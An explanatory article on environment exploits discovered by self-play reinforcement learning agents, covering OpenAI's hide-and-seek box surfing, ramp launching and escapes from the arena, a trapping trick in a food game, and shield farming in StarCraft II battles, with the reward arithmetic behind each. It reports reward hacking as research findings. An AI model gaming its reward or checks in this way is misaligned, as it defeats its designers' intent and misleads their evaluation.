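# Environment exploits found by agents trained through multi-agent self-play

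## What are self-play, autocurricula and environment exploits?

Self-play trains a computer program at a game by having it compete against copies of itself. Researchers have used it to build programs that match or beat expert humans at backgammon, Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and to teach simulated bodies to wrestle and to shoot at a goal. Occasionally, a program trained this way wins in a way the game's designers did not intend. For example, it may find an error in the simulated physics or a gap in the rules and base its whole strategy on it. Such a strategy is called an environment exploit. The best-known examples come from a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI, an American AI company, published in 2019.

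### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. It acts in an environment, which consists of the simulated world, its rules, its reward, and the interface through which the agent sees and acts. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the world moves to its next state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is a neural network. An episode is one complete play of the game, from the start to the reset. Training runs many episodes (hundreds of millions in the hide-and-seek study) and gradually adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

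Training optimizes only the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If a designer also wants wins to look sporting, for example, training can't account for that unless it is built into the reward or the environment.

### Self-play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines self-play by the agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play is useful because it gives the agent opponents near its own level. A beginner that plays a champion loses every episode, so good and bad moves earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. The same is true against an opponent so weak that the agent always wins. Against an opponent between these extremes, a slightly better move turns some losses into wins. A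 designer could build such opponents by hand, but would have to keep building stronger ones for as long as the agent kept improving. A copy of the agent is at roughly the right level from the first episode and improves whenever the agent does.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) stated in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that, at any skill level, an environment full of agents of that level is suitably hard. They also observed that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment itself. Their simulated worlds were fairly simple, yet the agents learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents. OpenAI made a stronger claim in *Competitive Self Play*, a post about simulated robots that push one another out of a sumo ring, describing the environment as "always the right difficulty".

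Leibo, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, that an agent trained only against its latest self may forget how to beat versions from much earlier in training. Strategies that had died out then become effective again. The usual remedy is to keep the old policies and draw opponents from as large and varied a set of them as possible. Some projects train a whole population of agents, called a league, together so that each meets varied opponents.

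An agent's best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. If πᵢ is player i's policy, π₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies and uᵢ is player i's payoff, the best response is the πᵢ that maximises uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). In self-play the other players are learning too, so π₋ᵢ keeps changing, and the best response changes with it.

### Autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues saw an opportunity in this instability and coined the word autocurriculum for what it produces. Their example starts with a one-player game, in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into Go, which people have studied for millennia. The grid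 is the same, so all the new difficulty comes from the opponent.

In machine learning, a curriculum is usually a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to guide learning, often from easy to hard. Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when several adapting things interact. By a challenge, they mean a change in how much reward a policy gets relative to the alternatives. For example, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, player one learns the best response to player two's current strategy. Player two then loses more often, so its training moves it to a different strategy. This changes player one's best response, and once player one has learned the new one, player two has to adapt again. Neither player has to experiment for its own sake, because following its reward leads it to new strategies as the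 other player changes. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", where "exploitation" means acting on the best policy found so far, not using loopholes.

The debt to biology is open. Leibo and colleagues borrow the term "arms race" from a 1979 paper in which the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs discussed arms races between and within species. A way of hunting that served a predator well loses its value as the prey evolves countermeasures, and the predator must then adapt in its turn. Leibo and colleagues write of "adaptive units", a term that covers a species, a learning program or a whole society, so that they can carry ideas from the study of evolution to the study of learning. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the hide-and-seek study, cite the same 1979 paper and present their training method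 as an attempt to set off such a race inside a physics simulator. (Autocurricula can also arise inside a cooperating group, when individual members gain by shirking, but competition is what drives the cases that follow.)

Competition between agents does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors every strategy loses to another, so agents that learn such a game can cycle through the same few strategies forever. How far agents progress also depends on their environment. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a simulated world for large numbers of competing agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Interesting behaviour appears only if the environment gives agents ways to compete, and these can include mistakes in the environment that help one side win.

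### The three places where a designer specifies a task

A designer has to specify each part of a training game, and these specifications can contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues formally define a game for several learning agents by its agents, the possible states of the world, the actions, the observations, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, the discount factor, and the distribution of starting states. Apart from the number of agents and the discount factor, these items fall into three groups. The reward function defines success. The states, transition probabilities and starting states define the world, including its rules and physics. The observations and actions define the interface, meaning what the agent can perceive and what commands it can give.

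*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind essay on agents that satisfy the letter of a task but not its intent, argues that the specification of a task includes the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Designers tend to worry most about the reward.

Two simulated players throw snowballs at each other from either side of a wall and score a point for each hit. One learns to throw so hard that the ball is in front of the wall at one time step and behind it at the next, so the simulator never registers a collision.

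The reward in this game is sensible, but the physics is faulty because the simulator advances in time steps and checks for contact only at the end of each one. The fault could instead be in the reward. If the scoring routine added a point for every time step in which a ball touched a player, a soft lob that came to rest on the opponent's shoulder would score more than a dozen clean hits. The fault could also be in the interface. If the program accepted a throw command at every time step, a player could throw faster than any arm could move and fill the air with snowballs.

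An environment exploit is a way of earning reward that depends on a feature of the environment, in any of these three places, that its designers did not intend or foresee. One can test for this dependence by removing the feature, for instance by giving the simulator a finer time step, and seeing whether the strategy stops working. The definition refers to the designers' intentions and implies nothing about the agent's motives. Early in training, some throws happen to be very hard, a few of them score, and training makes hard throws more likely. Training rewards these points whether or not the designers intended them to be won that way. The definition also excludes weaknesses in the opponent. A player that wins because its rival never ducks is exploiting a flaw in the rival's policy, not necessarily one in the environment.

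Designers often miss exploits because they leave constraints unstated, according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning systems that surprised their makers. A simulated task is a simplified version of the real one, and its "physics, rules, and interfaces" cover only the behaviour its designers thought of. Human players fill the gaps with common sense and physical intuition, but an agent has only what the designers implemented. Krakovna and colleagues similarly attribute simulator bugs to a failure of abstraction, in which the designer makes a false assumption about the world, usually without noticing. For example, a person who builds a wall in a simulator assumes that it will stop things and is unlikely to write that assumption down.

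### Faults in the reward and faults in the world

Environment exploits are a form of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking can also happen without any unforeseen feature in the environment. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a 2021 competition on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Since agents almost never manage that, researchers commonly train them on the game's running score, which gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. The monsters and points worked as the game's makers intended, but the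 score was a poor proxy for the goal.

On this basis Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking according to where the fault lies. Sometimes the reward signal itself is flawed, as with the NetHack score: the agent does something valid under the scoring rules that defeats their purpose. At other times the reward may be reasonable, but glitches, omissions or unintended interactions in the learning environment let the agent get round the challenge. The remedies differ accordingly. A flawed reward generally calls for a change in what the agent earns points for, whereas a weak environment calls for a bug fix, or for a rule that enforces what everybody had taken for granted. (Dharna and colleagues use "environment" more narrowly than the definition given earlier, since they set it against the reward. They would presumably file the ball that rests on a shoulder under flawed rewards.)

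They also concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the world jointly specify a task. If the designer thickened the wall that the snowball skips through, for example, the exploit would be classed as a physics bug. If the designer instead deducted points for any throw above a certain speed, it would look like a mistake in the scoring, even though the player did the same thing in both cases. Dharna and colleagues classified some of their own cases by how they were repaired. They write that one of the hide-and-seek tricks could easily have gone among the reward cases, but they placed it with the environment cases because the researchers had changed both the reward and the environment. They also placed a StarCraft II case there because its designers altered the simulator. Had those designers penalised the agents instead, the same behaviour would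 have counted as the other kind of reward hacking.

This classification is awkward because it depends on what engineers did afterwards, so it can't categorize a loophole that nobody has yet repaired. It does, however, highlight a practical difference between the two repairs. A thicker wall makes the trick impossible, whereas a penalty only makes it less rewarding. If a hit through the wall earns one point and the penalty deducts half a point, the player still gains by throwing through the wall.

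## How did OpenAI's hide-and-seek game work, and what did the agents learn?

Baker and colleagues rewarded their agents almost entirely for hiding and seeking. The agents could move boxes, climb ramps and build shelters, but they earned no points for doing so. They used the boxes and ramps because these affected who could see whom. Their least expected strategy depended on a small detail of how they moved.

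### The rules

The game takes place on a square floor with randomly generated, fixed walls and rooms. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, simulates how the agents and objects move and collide. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes (some of them elongated) and two ramps. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp. The layout changes each episode, so an agent can't rely on memorising one good hiding place.

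An episode lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 (40%) are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward, so the hiders can spend it rearranging the arena without giving up any reward.

At every step, an agent can do three things at once:

- **Move.** The agent, a simulated sphere, applies a force to its own body along the floor and a torque that turns it.
- **Grab.** This binds the agent to the nearest object for as long as it keeps the action switched on.
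- **Lock.** This fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

Agents can grab or lock only nearby objects in front of them. Instead of images, each agent receives its own position and velocity, those of the objects and agents in its view, and distance readings in all directions, like those from a laser scanner. The simulator leaves out the positions and velocities of objects and agents behind a wall or behind the agent's back.

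In the 144 steps after the preparation phase, each hider receives +1 for every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 for every step when a seeker sees any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. A well-hidden hider still loses a point whenever a seeker spots a teammate, so it benefits from sheltering its teammates too. The only other part of the reward is a 10-point penalty for agents that go too far outside the play area, which OpenAI describes as a way to keep behaviour within "a reasonable space".

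### The training

Baker and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of play, PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. The expectation comes from a second neural network, the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from the current situation onwards.

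The value function, used only in training, estimates each agent's prospects from the full state of the game, including agents and objects that the agent can't see. This makes its estimates more accurate, since a hider's prospects depend heavily on whether a seeker is around the next corner. The policy never gets this information, so each agent acts on its own observations and memory of the episode.

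Hiders and seekers share one set of policy parameters, so a single network plays both sides and learns from both. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate parameters also went through every stage described below, but needed more episodes. Training ran on the system OpenAI had built for OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 program. Bowen Baker, the lead author, told Inverse that the agents played nearly 500 million games within five days. At 240 time steps a game, that is more than 100 billion steps.

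### The six stages

At first, the agents simply ran. Seekers learned to chase and hiders learned to flee, and neither side made much use of the objects.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts around themselves. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together or against existing walls and locked them in place. Teammates often fetched one box each. Chasing was now of little use to the seekers, because the hiders were behind locked boxes.

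After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the side of a fort, climb it and jump in. This time the hiders needed only 10 million episodes to respond. Before building, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where the fort would stand, and locked them there. Their speed is not very surprising, since they had been moving and locking boxes for tens of millions of episodes and had 96 free steps to do the same to two ramps.

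Baker and colleagues originally believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. The seekers could not move the ramps, the fort was too tall to climb without one, and the researchers saw no other way in. They kept training, and after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort, where they could look over the walls. This "box surfing" works because the move action pushes on an agent's body even when the agent isn't standing on the floor, and a box that the agent has grabbed moves with it.

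The hiders answered by locking every box they weren't using before they built their fort, which left the seekers with nothing to ride. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this surf defence appeared after 458 million games. (The magazine puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million, slightly later than the figure in the paper.)

The gaps between stages are very uneven. The longest, about 270 million episodes, came just before box surfing, probably because box surfing helps a seeker only after several steps in the right order. A seeker gains nothing by dragging a box towards a locked ramp, or by climbing the ramp and staying there. Training can reinforce the sequence only after some seeker has completed it by chance and spotted a hider as a result. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a later OpenAI paper that uses the same game,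 says that skill discovery in hide-and-seek depends on an agent finding out by chance that handling an object in a certain way gives it an advantage.

The researchers had foreseen only some of these strategies. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team, and Baker told Inverse that box surfing surprised them most. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the six strategies. Box surfing fits the definition of an environment exploit, since it depends on a feature of the movement rules whose consequences the designers had not foreseen. Fort building and ramp use don't fit it, because the designers put movable boxes, ramps and a lock action into the game and the agents used them more or less as one would expect.

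Surf defence is an unusual remedy for an exploit because the hiders made the seekers' trick harder to carry out without any change to the physics or the reward. They did this with the lock action, which they had from the start.

### How the researchers told the stages apart

Reward alone does not show how much the agents have learned. Hider reward rose when hiders learned to build forts and fell when seekers learned to use ramps, but one team's gain is the other's loss, so the reward shows only which side is ahead. It stays flat whether both sides are improving at the same rate or have both stopped learning.

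Reward can also fall while agents are learning a useful strategy. Baker and colleagues note that hider reward kept falling even after the hiders had discovered surf defence, a sensible response to surfing. They think that teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock all the boxes. A lone hider could have up to nine boxes to lock in 96 steps of preparation. Seekers that surfed were still winning more often than before, so someone watching only the reward would have concluded that the hiders had learned nothing.

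Ratings such as Elo, which is used in chess, can show whether a policy is improving relative to its earlier versions. OpenAI notes that these ratings cannot show whether the improvement came from a new strategy or from refining an old one.

Baker and colleagues recorded the largest distance that any box or ramp moved, both over the whole game and during the preparation phase, and counted how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end of each. Most of the stages changed these measurements. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more in the main part of the game, when seekers are free to move. Ramp defence raised the number of ramps locked during preparation, and surf defence raised the number of boxes locked.

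Seekers can't act during the preparation phase, so any object that moves then was moved by a hider. Kanitscheider and Edwards rely on this to tell two of the stages apart by how the ramp moves. An increase in the ramp's total displacement indicates that seekers have learned to use it, and an increase during preparation indicates that hiders have learned to take it away.

OpenAI concedes that statistics on total movement don't show which direction an object went, and that good measures will become harder and more expensive to design as environments grow. Unforeseen behaviour is also hard to measure because researchers have to choose what to count before they know what the agents will do. If a box travels a long way during the main phase, a seeker could be dragging it or riding it, and someone has to watch the game to find out which.

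### How dependable the sequence is

The curves that Baker and colleagues published average three independent training runs, which went through the same stages. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a Tsinghua University paper about a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, later reproduced part of the result using the same environment settings, policy network and PPO settings. Its agents went through chasing, box locking, ramp use and ramp locking, and reached ramp locking up to five times faster than OpenAI's in hours of training. The replication isn't fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both studies, but it is good evidence that the early stages don't depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's software. It stops at ramp locking, so it doesn't show how reliably box surfing appears.

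Even the earlier stages can appear later, or not at all, if the game changes a little. Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the episodes, and with the same computing resources the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. Kanitscheider and Edwards studied a simpler version with two hiders, two seekers, one ramp, and a single room in the corner of the arena. They enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres and doubled the episode length to 160 steps. With objects placed at random, seekers learned to use the ramp in only 60% of the training runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in 25%. Each stage makes the next one worth learning, but agents still have to come across the new behaviour, which is less likely when useful objects are farther away.

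*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report on simulated worlds for training agents, describes a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker who take turns. Both are controlled by a pretrained AI model that sees the arena through generated video images, acts by writing short Python programs, and keeps written notes on what worked. The model plays in rounds of five games and revises its notes after each round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games). In OpenAI's study, where the agents started from nothing, the same two milestones took about 25 million and 100 million games.

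*AgentGarten* rightly warns against reading this as a ratio of learning efficiency. OpenAI's agents began with random parameters and had to learn how objects behave, whereas a pretrained model already has general knowledge of ramps and walls from its training data, which may well include descriptions of the 2019 study. The comparison shows how quickly such a model can use that knowledge in a physics simulator. It is weaker evidence about how agents discover a strategy that nobody has described to them, as OpenAI's agents did with box surfing.

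### Whether the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues also trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks, such as building a shelter or arranging boxes to match a blueprint. On three of the five, these agents did better than both agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained with a curiosity bonus. OpenAI acknowledged that the improvement was not drastic and attributed the mixed results to skills that were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily.

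Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work of this kind aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never met before. The tests suggest that the hide-and-seek agents mostly adapted to a niche. They could place a box precisely enough to seal a fort, but had trouble using the same skill in other tasks.

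## How did box surfing, ramp launching and escape from the arena work?

Box surfing is the best known of the hide-and-seek exploits because it became one of the six stages, but the agents found at least three more. Seekers launched themselves off ramps, hiders forced ramps out through the arena's walls, and hiders ran out of the arena with a box as a shield. OpenAI says agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit either the environment or the physics engine. Box surfing exploited the environment's rules for moving and grabbing, which OpenAI wrote, while forcing a ramp through a wall exploited how the physics engine handles collisions.

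### Box surfing

In one episode shown by Baker and colleagues, a lone hider locks both ramps and hides in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. A seeker then rides a square box from one of the ramps to the edge of the fort and jumps in.

Box surfing is possible because agents can push themselves without touching the ground and can grab an object while standing on it. A grab holds the object in a fixed position relative to the agent, so when a seeker on top of a box grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too.

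A person couldn't do this. Someone who stands on a crate, holds on to it and tries to drive it forward has to push backwards on the crate with their feet, so the two forces cancel and the crate stays more or less where it is. Only something outside the pair, such as the floor or a wall, can set it moving. In hide-and-seek, the force of the move action has no such counterpart. If F is that force, f is the friction between the box and the floor, and m and M are the masses of agent and box, then whenever F is greater than f the pair accelerates at

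(F − f) / (m + M).

Box surfing requires both the grab and a movement force that works off the ground. Without the grab, the seeker would push itself off the edge of the box. If the force worked only on the ground, the seeker would stand still on the box it was holding.

Baker and colleagues trace surfing to the design of the move action. MuJoCo correctly computed the effect of a force that the game's designers had told it to apply, so a more accurate physics engine or a finer time step would not prevent surfing. Of the three places where a designer specifies a task, the oversight lies in the interface. Letting agents push only when they are on the floor would prevent surfing, but it would also stop them from climbing ramps. A narrower rule would work, such as switching off the force while an agent is holding the object it stands on.

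By locking the ramps at the edge of the play area, the hiders unintentionally gave the seekers a fixed way to climb onto boxes. Some hiders instead took the ramps inside the fort, which left the seekers nothing to climb.

Surfing appears in the movement statistics only as a slight increase in box movement during the main phase. OpenAI did not change the rules to stop surfing, and the hiders responded by locking their spare boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The gains were probably small partly because there are at most nine boxes to lock, and sometimes only three.

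The researchers seem to have had mixed feelings about the trick. Baker called it "exciting" in Quanta Magazine. In the paper, Baker and colleagues present it as evidence of growing sophistication, but they also list it first among the "unwanted behaviors" that better methods of building environments should prevent.

### Launching off ramps

Seekers also found they could launch themselves into the air, which was faster than climbing a ramp. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, a seeker could do this by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

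Part of this is what any ramp does. A slope pushes back on whatever runs into it at right angles to its own surface, so some of the push is upwards. An agent that leaves the top of a ramp with slope θ at speed v has an upward speed of v sin θ, and with gravity g it rises a further

v² sin²θ / 2g

before it starts to fall. Doubling the speed quadruples the extra height, so a seeker benefits from a long run-up. The move action helps again here, because a seeker that has left the ramp can still push itself forwards in mid-air and so steer over the wall.

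Part of the lift in ramp launching may come from a flaw in the physics. MuJoCo, like many engines, lets bodies overlap slightly and then pushes them apart. An agent that runs hard into the gap between a ramp and a wall overlaps with both, and the only free direction is up. This would explain why the angle matters so much, but it is unclear how much of the lift came from this squeezing and how much from the ramp's slope.

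Ramp launching gave seekers a way over walls without a box. Baker and colleagues describe no fix, and one may not have been needed, because the hiders' defence against ordinary ramp use also works against launching. If hiders lock a ramp far from their fort, a seeker can still launch from it but can't get over the fort's walls.

### Forcing ramps out through the walls

The hiders' best defence would be an arena without ramps, and they learned to create one by abusing the contact physics to force ramps out through the walls. Baker and colleagues mention this sort of trick only briefly, as agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations to their advantage".

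Ramps probably escape because of the same soft collisions. The engine separates overlapping bodies with a finite force that grows as they overlap, so a hider that holds a ramp and pushes it hard enough against a wall can make it sink in. The engine then tries to separate the ramp and wall by the shortest route, which leads out of the far side once the ramp is more than halfway through. Unlike the snowball in the earlier example, which passed through its wall because the simulator never detected a collision, the ramp escapes even though the simulator detects the collision at every step.

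Removing a ramp from the arena helps the hiders more than locking it, because seekers can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box. With both ramps gone, seekers could neither climb into a fort nor get onto a box to surf, so the hiders would no longer have to lock their spare boxes.

Since the fault is in the physics, the direct fix is to change the physics, for example with thicker walls or a limit on how hard an agent can push. OpenAI could also penalize the result, and it did so in a simpler version of the game, which has one room in a corner of the arena and a ramp that nobody can lock. The hiders therefore have more reason than usual to get rid of the ramp. Baker and colleagues gave agents on both teams a negative reward if they took an object outside the environment. With this penalty, the hiders learned to drag the ramp into their room during the preparation phase and then block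 the doors with boxes, which kept the ramp from the seekers just as well without exploiting the physics. For the main game, the researchers mention a penalty only for agents that leave the arena.

### Running away with a box

Hiders could leave the arena in some episodes because OpenAI randomised the presence and position of its outer walls. When there were no outer walls, a hider could pick up a box during the preparation phase, carry it onto the open floor and keep running while the seekers stood still for 96 steps.

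A hider that escapes the arena needs a box to stay hidden. Agents can see a target within a 135-degree cone in front of them unless something blocks the view, and Baker and colleagues mention no maximum distance. A hider running across an empty plane would therefore stay visible however far it got, unless it held a box between itself and the seekers.

Distance also makes the shield better. Suppose a hider holds a box of width w at a distance s from its body, and a seeker stands a distance d away, directly behind the box. By similar triangles, the seeker has to move sideways by about

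d × w / 2s

before it can see the centre of the hider. For a box one metre wide held half a metre away, this is simply d. A seeker ten metres behind has to go ten metres to the side, and the hider can undo all of that by turning a little. A seeker close behind could slip round the box in a step or two, but the hider's head start means that seekers rarely begin close.

Hiders did not necessarily win this way whenever they could leave. The strategy is hard to beat once a hider has learned all of it, but it is hard to learn, because a hider gains nothing by running off without a box, which leaves it visible, or by carrying a box the wrong way round. Baker and colleagues list running away among the "small inaccuracies" that their agents exploited and do not claim that it won every time.

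"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also reports tests with less randomisation, which help show when hiders prefer a moving shield to a fort. The seven training settings differed in team size, the number and shape of the boxes, starting positions and walls. All three settings with random walls produced the full six stages, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, four stages appeared with teams of one to three agents, and only two with one agent on each side. In two of the three settings with single agents and no walls, the hiders settled on running away with a box as a moving shield.

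The hiders were presumably running about within bounds, since Baker and colleagues report changing only the randomisation, which would have left the penalty for leaving in place. A lone hider on open ground has no walls to build against and no teammate to fetch the other boxes, and carrying one box is much less work than building a closed fort. But the researchers call this strategy less sophisticated, and training that settled on it produced no ramp use or surfing.

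OpenAI used the reward to keep hiders in the arena. Permanent outer walls would have been the most direct way, but they would have removed some of the variety that seems to help the later stages appear.

### How large the penalty had to be

The main game gives an agent a reward of −10 if it goes outside an 18-metre square. The square is larger than the play area, so an agent that steps just past the edge of the play area is not penalised. A seeker that chases a hider out of the square is penalised too. The penalty deters escape only if it outweighs what a hider gains by leaving, which depends on whether the penalty is applied once or at every step.

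A hidden hider scores 2 points more per step than one in view, so staying hidden for all 144 scored steps earns 288 points more than being seen throughout. A single penalty of 10 for running away would cancel the gain from only five steps. A hider that expected to be in view for the entire episode could run away, take the penalty once and finish with 144 − 10 = 134 points instead of −144.

A penalty of 10 points for every step outside the arena removes the incentive to escape. A hidden hider outside scores 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while a hider in full view inside scores −1. Over 144 steps, the totals are −1,296 and −144. Any penalty above 2 points per step would be enough.

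Baker and colleagues do not state explicitly whether agents receive the −10 penalty at every step or only once, but every step is much more likely. They describe the penalty in the same way as the +1 and −1 rewards, which agents certainly receive at each step. A one-time penalty would also require the game to track which agents had already received it, and a paper that describes the rules in this much detail would probably have mentioned that.

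The 96-step preparation phase also suggests that the penalty applies at every step. If the suspension of rewards during this phase includes the penalty, a hider could avoid a one-off penalty by leaving the arena before the seekers start moving. A penalty at every step would still apply to any hider outside when scoring begins.

### The food-protection game

Baker and colleagues also tried a penalty near the walls in another game, with a rather different effect. In that game, they removed visibility from the reward and had the two teams compete over food, to see whether a more direct contest would lead hiders to build larger structures.

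The game takes place in an empty, walled arena. Fifty food pellets are scattered in a central square whose sides are two-thirds as long as the arena's. Two seekers try to collect the pellets, and three hiders try to stop them. There are seven elongated boxes to build with. Each pellet collected disappears permanently, gives every seeker 3 points and takes 3 from every hider, so each hider's final score is between −150 and 0. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the first 100, both teams during the next 40, and only the seekers during the last 60.

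After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders learned to trap the seekers during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move. Two hiders pushed the two seekers into a corner of the arena while the third followed at a distance. As soon as the others had finished, the third fetched a box and closed the trap without shutting in the other two hiders. The hiders used two elongated boxes so that the seekers could not force their way out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a big fort around as much food as possible, which never happened, and they write that the trapping was "completely surprising".

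Hiders could move seekers during the preparation phase because the seekers were unable to act but their bodies could still be pushed. The designers evidently intended the phase to give hiders a head start on building. Anchoring the seekers to the floor for the first 100 steps would have prevented this.

Another food game helps to explain why the big fort never appeared. In that game, the hiders had eight elongated boxes, and a single pellet reappeared somewhere else in a central square each time a hider ate it. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion samples. When the sides were one-fifth as long, this took 45 billion. When they were one-quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. In the food-protection game, the square's sides were more than two and a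 half times as long as that, and the hiders had one box fewer. Fencing in two seekers in a corner, where the arena's walls form two of the sides, takes far less material than fencing in fifty pellets.

To keep the hiders near the food, Baker and colleagues penalized them 1 point for being too close to the arena's walls after the preparation phase. They also tried the game without this penalty, and with it applied throughout the episode. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three versions, but needed very different amounts of training.

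| Penalty near the walls | Samples before the trap appeared | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 35 billion | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | about 70 billion | The hiders pushed the seekers in, then got out and closed the trap |
| Throughout the episode | about 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with an elongated box |

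The hiders' tactics in each version follow from what was penalized. In the second, they lose no points for pushing the seekers into the corner, because they do it before the penalty begins. But hiders can't move during the last 60 steps, so if the penalty applies at every step, one left beside the wall would keep losing points until the end. This is a good reason for the third hider to leave the others a way out. In the last version, pushing is penalized too, so the hiders used a long box to reach the corner from a safe distance.

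Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but none prevented the trap. Baker and colleagues had not designed the penalty for that purpose, so it wasn't a failed fix. Still, the result shows that a penalty can delay a trick without removing it if agents can find another way to carry it out. The hide-and-seek penalty was more effective because it applied to escape itself and was larger than anything a hider could gain by escaping.

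Seekers in the main hide-and-seek game also stand still for the first 96 steps, but Baker and colleagues don't report hiders penning them in there. The reason is probably the layout rather than the time available, because the main game usually has interior walls and rooms between a seeker and the nearest useful corner.

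## Which other competitive simulations have produced unintended tricks?

Researchers have reported first-hand on loopholes in at least four games besides hide-and-seek. In three of them, a set of StarCraft II battles, a tic-tac-toe tournament and a video game about robots, only one side was learning. In the fourth, a drone simulator from 2026, the pursuers and the evader were both learning.

### Damaging the same shields again and again

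*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II for testing whether a team of agents can learn to cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn, commands the enemy army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents.

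By default, the agents share a reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. Damage to shields counts too. Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's races, have shields that absorb damage before their health suffers and that grow back if nobody hits the unit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shield recover and damaging it again when they could have killed the unit.

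The trick works because the reward counts the points that enemies lose and ignores the points they regain. Let hₜ be an enemy's health and shield points at time step t. If the reward counted changes in both directions, they would add up to h₀ − h_T over an episode of T steps, and the agents could never earn more than the enemy's starting points. If it counts only losses, the total is

h₀ − h_T + R,

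where R is the number of points the enemy regained along the way. The agents can increase R for as long as the battle lasts. According to *SMAClite* (2023), a paper about a lighter version of the benchmark, the rewards are scaled so that an episode's total should lie between 0 and 20, but regeneration can push it above 20.

Farming shields also delays the reward for finishing the battle. Suppose the agents would earn B by finishing now, or could first farm for one step, earn F, and finish afterwards. With discount factor γ, farming is better if F + γB > B, that is, if

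F > (1 − γ)B.

Samvelyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so farming gives a higher return than finishing immediately if it yields on average more than 1% of B per step, including the steps spent waiting for shields to recover. If finishing is worth 10 points, the threshold is 0.1 points per step. The best plan would be to farm until shortly before the time limit and then kill the enemy to collect the winning bonus as well.

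Farming could be hard to recognise in a short clip because it can look like kiting, a standard StarCraft technique in which a unit retreats from a chasing enemy, turns to shoot, and retreats again. In one SMAC battle, three long-range units face five Protoss fighters and can win only by kiting for at least 100 time steps. The win rate is a better guide than a clip, since agents that farm until time runs out have a high reward but rarely win. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend win rate as the main measure of performance.

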